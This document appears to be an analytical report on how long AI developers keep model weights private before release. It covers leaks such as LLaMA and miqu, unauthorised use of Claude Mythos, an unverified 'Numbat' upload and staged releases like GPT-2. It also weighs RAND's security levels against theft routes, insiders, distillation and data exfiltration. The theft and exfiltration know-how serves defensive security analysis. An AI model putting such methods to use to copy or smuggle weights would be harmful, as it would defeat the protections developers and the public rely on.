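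A more practical measure is to keep the weights off the host for as long as possible. Hugging Face needs a copy in time for launch day, but not three months earlier. A developer that has to store files there sooner could encrypt them and keep the key somewhere else. Hugging Face then couldn't run or test the model, but that doesn't matter much until the launch approaches.

### Use of Claude Mythos without the weights

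Anthropic announced the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. A small group in a private online forum got access the same day and then used the model regularly, according to a Bloomberg report of 21 April that SiliconANGLE (2026) summarised. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that this helped the group get in. The members also guessed the model's location from apparently minor details about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had stolen earlier from another supplier, the AI training startup Mercor.

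Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (an outside supplier's systems). The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that supplier. On 23 April, Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported that the group still had access. But according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), Anthropic said it had revoked the access and had no other concerns of this kind.

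The group could send questions to Mythos and read the answers. Fortune described the model as leaked, but nobody has reported that the group copied its weights. Once Anthropic shut off access, the group could no longer use Mythos, whereas people who had downloaded LLaMA still had a working copy after Meta closed the leaker's link.

Users keep the model's answers even after their access is revoked, and these could include a working attack on somebody's software or enough examples to help train another model. Bloomberg's source, an anonymous person familiar with the group's activities, said that the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity work. If so, little harm was done, but the claim did not come from Anthropic's records of what people had asked.

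For measuring closed periods, Mythos counts as a failure of restricted access rather than a weight leak, because its weights stayed private as far as anyone knows. The restriction failed for this small group on the first day.

Outside services can also expose a company's internal information without exposing its models. In October 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #192* that red teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, had got into Anthropic's workplace chat on Slack through flaws in third-party products. A company wouldn't normally store weights there, but an intruder could learn from employees' messages where the weights are and who can open them. The Mythos group had benefited from that sort of information.

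### Testing the Numbat claim

By 1 November 2026, an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, had posted what purported to be a stolen Anthropic model. The user described it in *numbat* as a checkpoint (a saved copy of an unfinished model) from the company's "next Mythos-class training run". The page showed 5,846 downloads in a month. Anthropic doesn't appear to have confirmed the claim, and users who discussed the files said they were probably fake.

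The uploader's first piece of evidence was the name "numbat". OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026) records that Anthropic had accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. According to burner22, a comment in that code mentioned numbat's launch. Anyone who had read the leaked code, or read about it, could therefore have used the name. It might have been good evidence before March 2026, when it was still secret, but it was almost no use by November.

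The second argument was that the design matched what people would expect from such a model. This is no better than the first, since a forger would naturally choose such a design.

The numbers on the page mostly fit together. burner22 claimed about 14 trillion weights in 772 pieces totalling 7.72 TB. The files supposedly use a format that stores each weight in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights. That comes to 4.5 bits per weight, so 7.72 TB would hold about 13.7 trillion weights. Hugging Face's counter showed only 6.8 trillion, which is roughly what it would show if it counted each byte as one weight, since a byte holds two 4-bit weights.

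This shows only that the uploader, or their software, could do the arithmetic. burner22 also emphasised that the stored values and their scales were consistent with each other, but random numbers run through an ordinary quantising program would be equally consistent. Checking for consistency can expose a careless fake, but it can't show who trained a model or whether anyone did.

The best test would be to run the model, but nobody could do that with the files listed, which included only the first of the 772 pieces, about 0.13% of the claimed total. burner22 told readers that the others were "all uploading". Running the complete model would also require about 85 of Amazon's specialised Trainium2 processors just to hold the weights, by the uploader's estimate.

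People could compare the leaked LLaMA files with Meta's own, and miqu's answers with Mistral Medium's. Neither check is possible for Numbat, because no outsider has an authorised copy and no public service offers the same unfinished model.

Researchers could still test a single piece. If it contains the table of word values, random filler should be easy to detect, because a trained language model usually stores similar values for words with related meanings. Researchers could also check whether the uploader had copied the values from a model that was already public. Passing both tests would make the piece more credible but wouldn't prove that it came from Anthropic.

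Confirmation from the developer would be far more convincing, and it can come from a copyright notice as well as a press statement. Anlatan's notice confirmed the NovelAI leak because the company had to claim the material as its own to ask GitHub to remove it. The lack of such a notice is weaker evidence that a leak is fake, since Mistral left miqu online even though it was real.

Trying a supposed leak can be dangerous. burner22 suggested loading the model with a setting that lets code from the page run on the user's computer. Many legitimate models with unusual designs need the same setting, but a famous company's "stolen" model would also be effective bait. Malicious files had already circulated under SDXL's name.

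Numbat does not belong in counts of leaked weights until better evidence appears. Including it would make closed deployments look less secure than the evidence supports, and would let any anonymous user change the reported leak rate by uploading a file.

### Theft that nobody announces

In all the confirmed leaks so far, somebody published the weights, which makes these leaks easy to study. A rival company or a state agency that stole a model would have good reasons to keep it secret, since publishing would give the model to the thief's own competitors and prompt the developer to look for the break-in. If the thief didn't publish, the developer would go on believing that its closed period was intact.

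The motive for this kind of theft grows with the model's abilities. When Anthropic announced Mythos, Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* observed that the incentives to steal the company's weights had just increased significantly. An intelligence service would value a model that finds unknown flaws in other countries' software, though it might have little use for an anime generator.

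None of these incidents is a confirmed case of covert weight theft, but they suggest that unauthorised activity can go on for some time before the public hears of it. The Mythos group used the model for two weeks, and Bloomberg learned about it because someone disclosed it. According to Fortune, the activity at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face intrusion began in May, about two months before the disclosure, though OpenAI says its own security team discovered the anomalous activity. A professional thief would presumably try harder to avoid attention than either the forum group or the agents did.

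The better a developer's detection is, the more it can trust the absence of an alarm. Suppose that the chance of a theft during a closed period is 5%, and that the developer would notice 60% of thefts. If it notices nothing, the chance that somebody has stolen the weights falls to about 2%. If it would notice only 10% of thefts, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. The developer could truthfully say "We have no evidence of theft" in both cases, but the statement offers almost no reassurance in the second.

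A covert theft is less damaging than a public leak in one way, because most people still can't get the model. Defenders keep their head start against ordinary criminals but lose it against the thief, who may be the most capable attacker they face. After a public leak, a hospital or power company can at least cancel other work and install urgent fixes. If it doesn't know the model has been stolen, it may leave those fixes until the week before the planned release.

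## Closed periods that lasted as planned

Reporters cover leaks, but when a developer publishes weights on the promised day, they write about the new model rather than the closed period. A list of leaks therefore can't show how often closed periods fail. Suppose several developers each hold back a model for a month, and two of the models leak. The failure rate is 10% if there were twenty developers and 50% if there were four, but someone collecting news of leaks would find two cases either way.

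Many closed periods that lasted as planned probably went unrecorded. Almost every open-weight model stays on its developer's servers for a while between the end of training and release, but most developers don't announce this delay. Successes can also be overcounted, because a theft that the thief keeps secret looks like a success. Nobody can fully correct for either error, but a few delays are publicly documented well enough to compare with the leaks.

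### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that writes coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It had trained four sizes but published only the smallest, with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media. It released the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion weights, on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019).

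OpenAI called this a staged release. Unlike with LLaMA or SDXL 0.9, the public could use weaker versions of the model while the strongest stayed private. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a review of large AI models, OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have set a final date in February. In August, its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* described a plan to release the full model "in a few months", unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774 million parameter version changed the company's mind. The November release kept to that loose schedule, which covered only the last part of the nine-month closed period.

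Four research organisations worked with the full model before its public release. Cornell University studied whether the model's text fooled readers, and the University of Oregon looked for bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested how well software could detect text from the model after fine-tuning. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use the model.

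It isn't clear how many of the four partners had a copy of the weights. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI gave partners a copy under a legal agreement, access through a secure interface, or both, but don't specify who got which. Texas and Middlebury worked on fine-tuned versions, which normally requires the weights, though they could have used the smaller public models for some of that work.

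Under the agreement, a partner could use the model only for approved research and couldn't pass it to anyone else. The partner had to report on its work every four weeks and send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was small. OpenAI negotiated these terms separately with each organisation, which it found slow. It also recognised that every additional partner made an early release through hacking or a leak more likely.

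No leak of the full GPT-2 model is known. OpenAI wrote in August that nobody had publicly released a model of that size, and the November edition of its report discusses rebuilt versions without mentioning a leaked copy. The partners were already studying the full model by August, so any copies they had stayed private for at least 66 days, and perhaps for several months. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) contrasts GPT-2's nine-month closed period with Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after Stability first let outsiders use the hosted model.

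### How two students rebuilt GPT-2

In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, trained and published a model the same size as the largest GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, states that neither student had worked on language models before.

The students started from the code for Grover, a similar model that other researchers had built to write and detect fake news, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. OpenAI had said it trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, so the students collected their own set the same way. They removed duplicates, very short pages and Wikipedia articles, which many tests draw on. They didn't know exactly how OpenAI had filtered its pages, and they tried to contact GPT-2's developers for details but failed.

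Training cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, and Google provided the computing time. The students reported that their model's perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of real text, was similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. Perplexity doesn't directly measure how convincing a model's own writing is, but two models with similar scores on the same text usually have similar abilities.

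The students argued that OpenAI's delay worked only if GPT-2 was hard to reproduce. Since two beginners had managed it, many other people could too. They also thought publishing would help defenders, because the best detectors of machine-written text were large language models.

A third student, Connor Leahy at the Technical University of Munich, also rebuilt GPT-2 and intended to publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he complained that the documentation for Google's AI chips was "a sprawling mess" and described solving problems by trial and error. His experience is a reason to be less confident than the Brown students were. Still, neither he nor the Brown students needed anything that OpenAI was keeping secret.

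OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2 in some form. If there were six, and each had a hypothetical 80% chance of agreeing to keep its model private, the chance that all six would agree was about 26%. One refusal matters far more than any one agreement because a published model saves everyone else the $50,000 cost of rebuilding it, while a private model benefits only the group that built it.

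The files stayed private for nine months, but the secrecy lost most of its value after about six. Solaiman and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, more or less accepted this, writing that "security through obscurity" could not be a valid strategy once the company had described the model and released smaller versions, because motivated people could reproduce it.

The last stage, when only the largest GPT-2 model was still withheld, probably protected little. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports a Cornell survey in which people rated the credibility of that model's text at 6.91 out of 10. The 774 million parameter version, which anyone could download from August, scored 6.72, and the 355 million version scored 6.07. There was therefore more reason to hold back the two largest models in May than to hold back only the largest in September.

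During the closed period, OpenAI monitored forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and this talk had declined by mid-May. It found no sign that anyone was writing the necessary software. Middlebury showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. It considered the detector too unreliable to use alone, and published it with the weights.

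This research was useful, but it doesn't show that the delay prevented abuse. Few people seem to have been ready to abuse GPT-2, and OpenAI admitted that it couldn't see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. By November other developers had released larger models. OpenAI finished the schedule anyway, partly to give later developers an example of a complete staged release.

*On the Opportunities and Risks* suggests that a neutral board could choose who gets early access, so that researchers who find something embarrassing needn't fear losing access. OpenAI chose its own partners, which may have helped it keep the model private but also gave it control over who could criticise the model before release.

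### AlphaFold 3, May to November 2024

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules and how they fit together, which helps researchers look for new drugs. Google DeepMind and its spin-off company Isomorphic Labs described it in the journal *Nature* in May 2024. Outsiders could use it only through a website and only for non-commercial work. The two companies kept the code and weights private.

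The reason was largely commercial. Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia* reports that DeepMind defended the arrangement as a balance between research access and its business interests, since Isomorphic was using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs. Safety seems to have mattered less. John Jumper, a senior developer of the system, reportedly said that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed any added risk of biological misuse.

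Scientists objected that they couldn't reproduce the published AlphaFold 3 results without the code and weights, and more than 500 signed a letter of protest. Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind then said the team was working on releasing the model, including the weights, "for academic use" within six months, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*.

DeepMind made this promise between 11 and 14 May, so the six-month deadline fell between 11 and 14 November. An update to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024) dates the release to 11 November. DeepMind therefore kept its promise, at most three days before the deadline. Accounts of the release don't mention a leak or any outside holder of the weights before that day.

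The terms for AlphaFold3 were much narrower than those of an open release. Anybody could download the code for non-commercial use, but only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights, on request (Human Progress, *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, quoting *Nature*). Scientists applied through a form, and approval took two or three days, according to Tom Goddard's post to a mailing list for users of scientific software (*AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, 2024). The terms also limited what people could do with the model's predictions, which only non-commercial organisations could use (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*, 2024).

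AlphaFold 3 went from a closed deployment to a gated download. The promise had covered only academic use, so the delay counts as ending on time, even though the public still couldn't get the file. After 11 November, each approved application added to the number of people holding the weights. Accounts from release day can't show whether all those scientists kept their copies private, so the evidence that the weights didn't leak is good for the first six months and much weaker for the period since.

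Rivals released their own models during those six months. HelixFold3 appeared in August, and Chai Discovery released Chai-1 by October, although accounts differ on how freely people could use it. BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* also lists an unrestricted version from Ligo Biosciences that could do only part of what AlphaFold 3 did.

The most important rival, Boltz-1, came out in the same month as DeepMind's weights. The MIT Jameel Clinic's *Democratizing science* reports that a team of the clinic's own PhD students built it in four months and that it was as accurate as AlphaFold 3. Businesses could use Boltz-1, so a drug company that DeepMind had excluded no longer needed DeepMind's permission or a leaked copy.

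The students had begun with the same approach as AlphaFold 3, according to MIT News' *Researchers introduce Boltz-1, open-source model predicting biomolecular structures*. DeepMind had published that approach in May. As with GPT-2, the developer kept the weights private but gave other people much of what they needed to produce their own. MIT News also says the commercial restriction started a worldwide race to build a version companies could use. Withholding the weights may therefore have encouraged competition that reduced the value of keeping them private.

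An exact copy of AlphaFold 3 took longer. In November 2024, people expected Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University and its partners to release OpenFold3 by the end of the year. A year later, it was still a preview version, and its makers aimed to reproduce AlphaFold 3 bit for bit (Drug Discovery Online, 2025). An exact copy may matter to scientists checking DeepMind's results, but a company looking for drugs only needs equally good predictions.

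### xAI's Grok models

Elon Musk's company xAI tends to publish a Grok language model after replacing it with a newer one. On 11 March 2024, Musk announced that xAI would open Grok, the chatbot on his social network X. The Verge's *xAI open sources Grok* reported that the weights were out by 17 March. xAI kept the promise, but it covered only six days, and Musk had not announced in advance how long the weights would stay private. The release of Grok-1 therefore provides almost no evidence about planned delays.

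In August 2025, xAI put the weights of Grok 2.5 on Hugging Face under a custom licence that limited commercial work based on them. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* also quotes Musk's promise that Grok 3 would follow "in about 6 months", which meant February 2026.

Grok 3 would have been a valuable test because its planned closed period, which began when xAI introduced it in February 2025, was about a year, longer than GPT-2's. Musk was asked again in February 2026 about open-sourcing it and answered "Yes", according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). But there doesn't seem to be any report that xAI had published the weights by the end of October, so it probably missed the date by at least eight months.

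If so, the weights have stayed private for about 20 months with no known leak, which counts in favour of xAI's security, but the closed period has lasted longer than planned. A researcher who had arranged a project around a February release would have been let down as badly as a defender whose promised time ran out early, though the missed release put nobody in danger. Delays like this are easy to overlook because missed releases get even less news coverage than actual ones.

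Some of xAI's other "open source" releases don't belong in the record, and counting them would make it look better than it is. In January 2026 xAI published the algorithm that chooses what people see on X. In July it published the source code of Grok Build, a programming tool, after users discovered that the tool had been uploading their files to xAI's servers. The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach* describes about 844,530 lines of code, but no weights.

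### Mistral Large 4 and other short delays in 2026

Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Press reports gave 27 October as the release date. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, after a closed period of 23 days. This was two days later than the press had reported, but within Mistral's deadline.

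The model is not known to have leaked, unlike Mistral's miqu. It isn't clear who held copies before release. Mistral gives selected partners, including the security firm Orange Cyberdefense, access to a specialised version of the model, but news.at doesn't say whether they receive the weights or when their access began.

Mistral accepts that the model could make real cyberattacks easier. It claims that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it measured among open models. Since 29 October, anybody with suitable hardware has been able to run the model unsupervised and try to remove the refusals. All the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight graphics processors, which is too much for a home user but affordable for a company or a well-funded criminal group.

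The 23-day delay probably gave defenders little protection. By Mistral's own account, open models from China score higher on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, so a person who wanted the most capable downloadable model could use one of those instead. The delay would have mattered more if Mistral Large 4 were unusually good at hacking for a model of its overall ability, which a general index can't show.

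Two Chinese developers also kept models private in 2026 without a leak ending the closed period early. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 each stayed private for about eleven days, though Z.ai chose to publish GLM-5.3 earlier than planned.

The delays for Mistral Large 4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 lasted about 45 days in total, and those for GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3 lasted about fifteen months in total. The five successes shouldn't count equally, because keeping a file private for eleven days is much easier than doing so for nine months. The recent cases suggest that a developer can probably manage a delay of a few weeks when it offers the model only as a service, but they are much weaker evidence that a plan to wait until the following year would work.

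Kimi K3 also shows how a company can lose its lead while its own weights stay private. Moonshot's tests put the model close to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and ahead of it in a few cases. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reports that White House officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Moonshot had not publicly responded. Whether or not the officials are right, Moonshot did not need Anthropic's weights, so Anthropic's security made no difference. Moonshot either copied part of what made Fable valuable through an ordinary service and published the result, or reached a similar level by its own work.

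K3's size slowed the effect. The weights take up about 1.4 TB, so cloud providers and large companies were likely to be the first to run it. But customers can rent the model from a cloud provider, and Anthropic does not control which safeguards that provider uses.

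## Why some closed periods held and others did not

The table groups fifteen cases by the access outsiders had before the leak or release. "Days held" runs from the first outside access.

| Model | Intention | Outside access | Outside holders | Route of the leak | Planned length | Days held | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full model (2019) | Staged open release | Copies, an interface or both | At most 4 organisations | No known leak | Not set at the start | At least 66 | None |
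| Stable Diffusion (2022) | Open release "soon" | Gated download | Just over 1,000 researchers | Reached 4chan, source unknown | 10–14 days, judging by the actual release | 5–9 | 36–50% |
| LLaMA (2023) | No open release announced | Gated download | Up to 4,000 researchers | Probably an approved applicant | No end set | At most 7 | No end set |
| SDXL 0.9 (2023) | Open release of version 1.0 | Gated download | Researchers and testers, number unknown | Torrent, source unknown | 26 days | 13–14 | 46–50% |
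| miqu (2024) | No open release announced | Copies for customers | A few customers | A customer's employee | No end set | At most 121 | No end set |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | Open release, no date | Shared with a co-developer | Runway | Co-developer published it | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Open release on 23 July | Probably copies for launch partners | Unknown | Probably a page made public by mistake | Unknown | Unknown | One day, percentage unknown |
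| gpt-oss (2025) | Open release | Unknown before launch | Unknown | Repositories briefly visible, weight leak unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown | None, or about 4 days |
| NovelAI (2022) | No open release announced | Service | None known | Break-in | No end set | 3 | No end set |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Release to academics | Service | None known | No known leak | About 6 months | About 6 months | None |
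| Grok 3 (2025) | Open release | Service | None known | No known leak | About 12 months | About 20 months so far | None, release overdue |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | No open release | Service for selected partners | None known | Unauthorised use, no known weight leak | No end set | Over 200 so far | No end set |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Open release | Service | Unknown | No known leak | Unknown | 11 | None |
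| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Open release | Service | Unknown | No known leak | 14 days | 11, ended by the developer | None |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | Open release by end of October | Service | Unknown | No known leak | 25 days | 23 | None |

The table leaves out the unverified Numbat files, the Hugging Face intrusion and Grok-1's six-day wait.

### Four possible explanations

Models with fewer outside holders generally stayed private for longer. All three gated downloads leaked within two weeks. Miqu went to a few customers and may have stayed private for four months, while GPT-2 went to at most four research organisations and has no known leak. But the number of holders doesn't explain every case. A single partner ended the closed period of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and NovelAI's model leaked even though the company doesn't seem to have given anyone a copy. LLaMA may have had four times as many holders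 as the first Stable Diffusion, yet both stayed private for roughly a week.

Whether outsiders received the model files or only used a service fits the table better. All four models that a developer definitely gave to outside researchers or customers leaked. In the seven cases where outsiders officially had access only to a service, one model leaked, NovelAI's.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Six of the seven services date from 2024 or later, whereas all four leaks from shared files had happened by January 2024, so developers may just have become better at security. The weights of the one early service, NovelAI, leaked within days of launch. Some developers of the recent models may also have given copies to launch partners without announcing it. On the other hand, including the many ordinary hosted models with no known leak would make services look safer.

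People might be keener to leak a small file because it is easier to copy and far easier to use. The three gated downloads and miqu fit this explanation, but GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 405B don't. GPT-2's full version had only 1.5 billion weights, about 6 GB at four bytes each, yet it stayed private for nine months. Llama 3.1 405B leaked even though it was about 820 GB and hardly anyone owned a computer that could run it. Size seems to affect how easily people can use a leaked model more than whether it leaks. Hobbyists were running LLaMA and miqu within days, but somebody who stole Kimi K3 would need a small data centre to get much out of it.

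Public demand is the hardest explanation to test, because nobody measured it before the leaks. People were certainly waiting for SDXL and Llama 3.1. But hardly anyone outside Mistral and its customers knew miqu existed, so the public can't have been asking for it. Interest in Mythos was strong enough that a group broke the access rules on the first day, yet its weights didn't leak. SDXL 0.9 leaked despite a promised release date, though such a date might still reduce the temptation to leak, because everyone will get the file soon anyway.

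These causes overlap too much for fifteen cases to separate them. The models that developers handed out as files were mostly ones that hobbyists wanted and could run, and most of these models went to large groups. Miqu and GPT-2 come closest to a fair comparison, because both went to only a few organisations. OpenAI seems to have taken more precautions than Mistral, which may be why miqu leaked and GPT-2 didn't, but with only one model on each side, it may also have been luck.

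### What each protection does and costs

Much of the public advice on guarding weights goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, which interviewed more than 30 security and AI experts for it.

The simplest measure is to keep fewer copies, which reduces the risk from both careless holders and break-ins. RAND treats keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls, because a thief can bypass the protections on the main copy by taking a forgotten one from a weaker machine. Restricting copies makes the weights less convenient to use, and the experts disagreed about how much convenience to give up. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impossible. Even with fewer copies, break-ins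 remain possible because a thief needs only one.

Hosted access, which the two senators had asked Meta about, lets researchers use a model without receiving a file they could share. OpenAI told VentureBeat for *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that it gives outsiders access through its programming interface so that the weights "remain controlled". The developer has to pay for the computing and build a way for researchers to fine-tune the model or look inside it.

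Weights can also be stolen from the servers that host a model. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes disguising the layout of weights in a graphics processor's memory, points out that companies usually train models on purpose-built clusters they control tightly, but serve customers from copies spread over rented processors and shared data centres in many places. A popular service may therefore give thieves more places to steal from than a model still in training.

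A service can also lose some of its value without its weights leaking. In September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, the FBI and CISA) accused six AI firms in China of running large-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In response to distillation, a developer can limit how many questions each account asks, but this also restricts legitimate heavy users.

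Vetting and contracts target people who might share a copy, and they suit small groups. OpenAI found it slow to negotiate separately with four partners over GPT-2, and nobody could have negotiated separately with LLaMA's 4,000 researchers. A clear contract is also the obvious way to prevent a dispute like the one with Runway. But a contract does little against a leaker who expects to stay anonymous, and neither vetting nor a contract binds an intruder who breaks into a partner's network. Marked copies, such as miqu's watermarked one, can make a contract easier to enforce after a leak, but the developer has to prepare and record a different version for each holder.

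Encryption needs special hardware to protect a model while it is running. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or during a transfer, but a processor has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted values in a sealed part of the hardware that runs only approved software. In principle, a developer could then install a model on a customer's premises without giving the customer a file it could copy, which would have suited Mistral's business well.

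The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as an important next step, though it wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists sensitive national security work as a setting where existing protected hardware may not be enough, and calls for stronger devices built around the weights. A developer has to buy suitable processors and adapt its software to them. Attackers can still exploit flaws in the hardware or use an insider who can get malicious software approved. Confidential computing also doesn't prevent distillation, because customers still receive the model's answers.

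Limits on outgoing data can slow the copying of weights because weights are huge and answers are small. Copying the 1.4 TB of Kimi K3 takes about 28 hours at 14 MB a second, but would take 162 days with a cap of 100 kB a second. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes also checking that the model would have produced the outgoing answers, so that an intruder can't easily hide pieces of the weights in them. The aim is to make covert copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

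A cap of 100 kB a second would allow only about 17 thousand-word answers per second, so a busy service would need a higher limit or many separate machines. RAND's experts disagreed about roughly this problem. Some considered output limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would fail and interfere with everyone's work. The protection also weakens as the closed period gets longer. At 100 kB a second, a thief would have less than a fifth of K3 after 30 days but two complete copies after a year. A network cap also wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

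Giving launch partners the weights later would mainly prevent leaks like that of Llama 3.1. Partners who get the weights three days before launch instead of three weeks have less time to make a page public by accident. They also have less time to find faults, so customers may run into those faults on launch day. Later delivery would not make the developer's own copies any safer.

### The five security levels

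RAND's report sorts these measures into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the controls of those below it and should usually stop a stronger kind of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Login by more than a password, access records |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
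| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

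The report lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from using stolen passwords to an armed break-in, and groups them into nine categories. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real targets. Some cost very little, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight are probably beyond criminals and disgruntled employees but within reach of governments.

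SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The people who leaked LLaMA and miqu both seem to have had authorised access. Even SL5 at headquarters would not have protected copies on other people's computers.

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest security levels but much less about the top ones. Opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop everybody to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND itself considered SL5 impossible to reach in 2024. It also thought that standard products and methods could not protect a system connected to the internet from a determined and capable state.

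In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept the 2024 levels for weights and added five parallel levels for the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. It identifies 44 ways to obtain this knowledge, which is harder to guard than weights because it sits in documents, conversations and people's heads. The developers of GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3 had published their methods, so rivals didn't need to steal them.

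A month later, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) set out 262 controls for the third level, to protect against 31 of the more feasible attack routes. It estimates an organisation can put them in place within six to twelve months. That is longer than most of the planned closed periods in the table, so a company that starts the work when it announces a delay will probably finish too late.

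Work on the highest level, Security Level 5 (SL5), is at an earlier stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI laboratories, who are drawing up a technical roadmap and a standard. Nevo, the 2024 report's first author, proposes a national programme to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Some SL5 requirements, such as secure facilities and trustworthy hardware suppliers, would take years to arrange even if everyone agreed on them today.

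### What developers claim in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic and Google have published security goals, but neither has published an independently tested RAND security level for its current systems. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap aims for models that are "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but says the company "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". The aim sounds closest to RAND's SL3, though "most attackers" could describe almost any level because most attackers have limited skill.

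In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would slow its staff, and it planned to put systems that run models into isolated environments soon. It had done less on the matching physical security. The company has set a July 2027 deadline for completing a strong majority of a longer list of security improvements. It keeps parts of the roadmap secret, partly to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable but makes the plan harder to judge.

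Anthropic's policy requires the company to protect against insiders but recommends that the industry guard against everyone up to and including the chief executive, with RAND's SL4 as the named standard, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an incident that it had contained within 90 minutes of learning about it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* confirmed from the report that nobody had taken weights. The quick response is encouraging, but the 90 minutes excludes any time before Anthropic found out about the incident.

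Google ties security to what a model can do. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version of Google's policy, reports a new "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2, which places it between SL2 and SL3. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that the previous version required Security Level 4, the highest level in that version, for models that could fully automate the work of any team improving Google's AI.

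Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company accept security below the recommended level if, for example, that security matches or exceeds what protects other models with similar abilities or risks. This makes some sense, because a thief who can get an equal model elsewhere gains little from Google's copy. But if several developers used the same rule, each could point to the others' weak security as a reason not to improve its own.

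These two companies are probably not typical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers promise to secure their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

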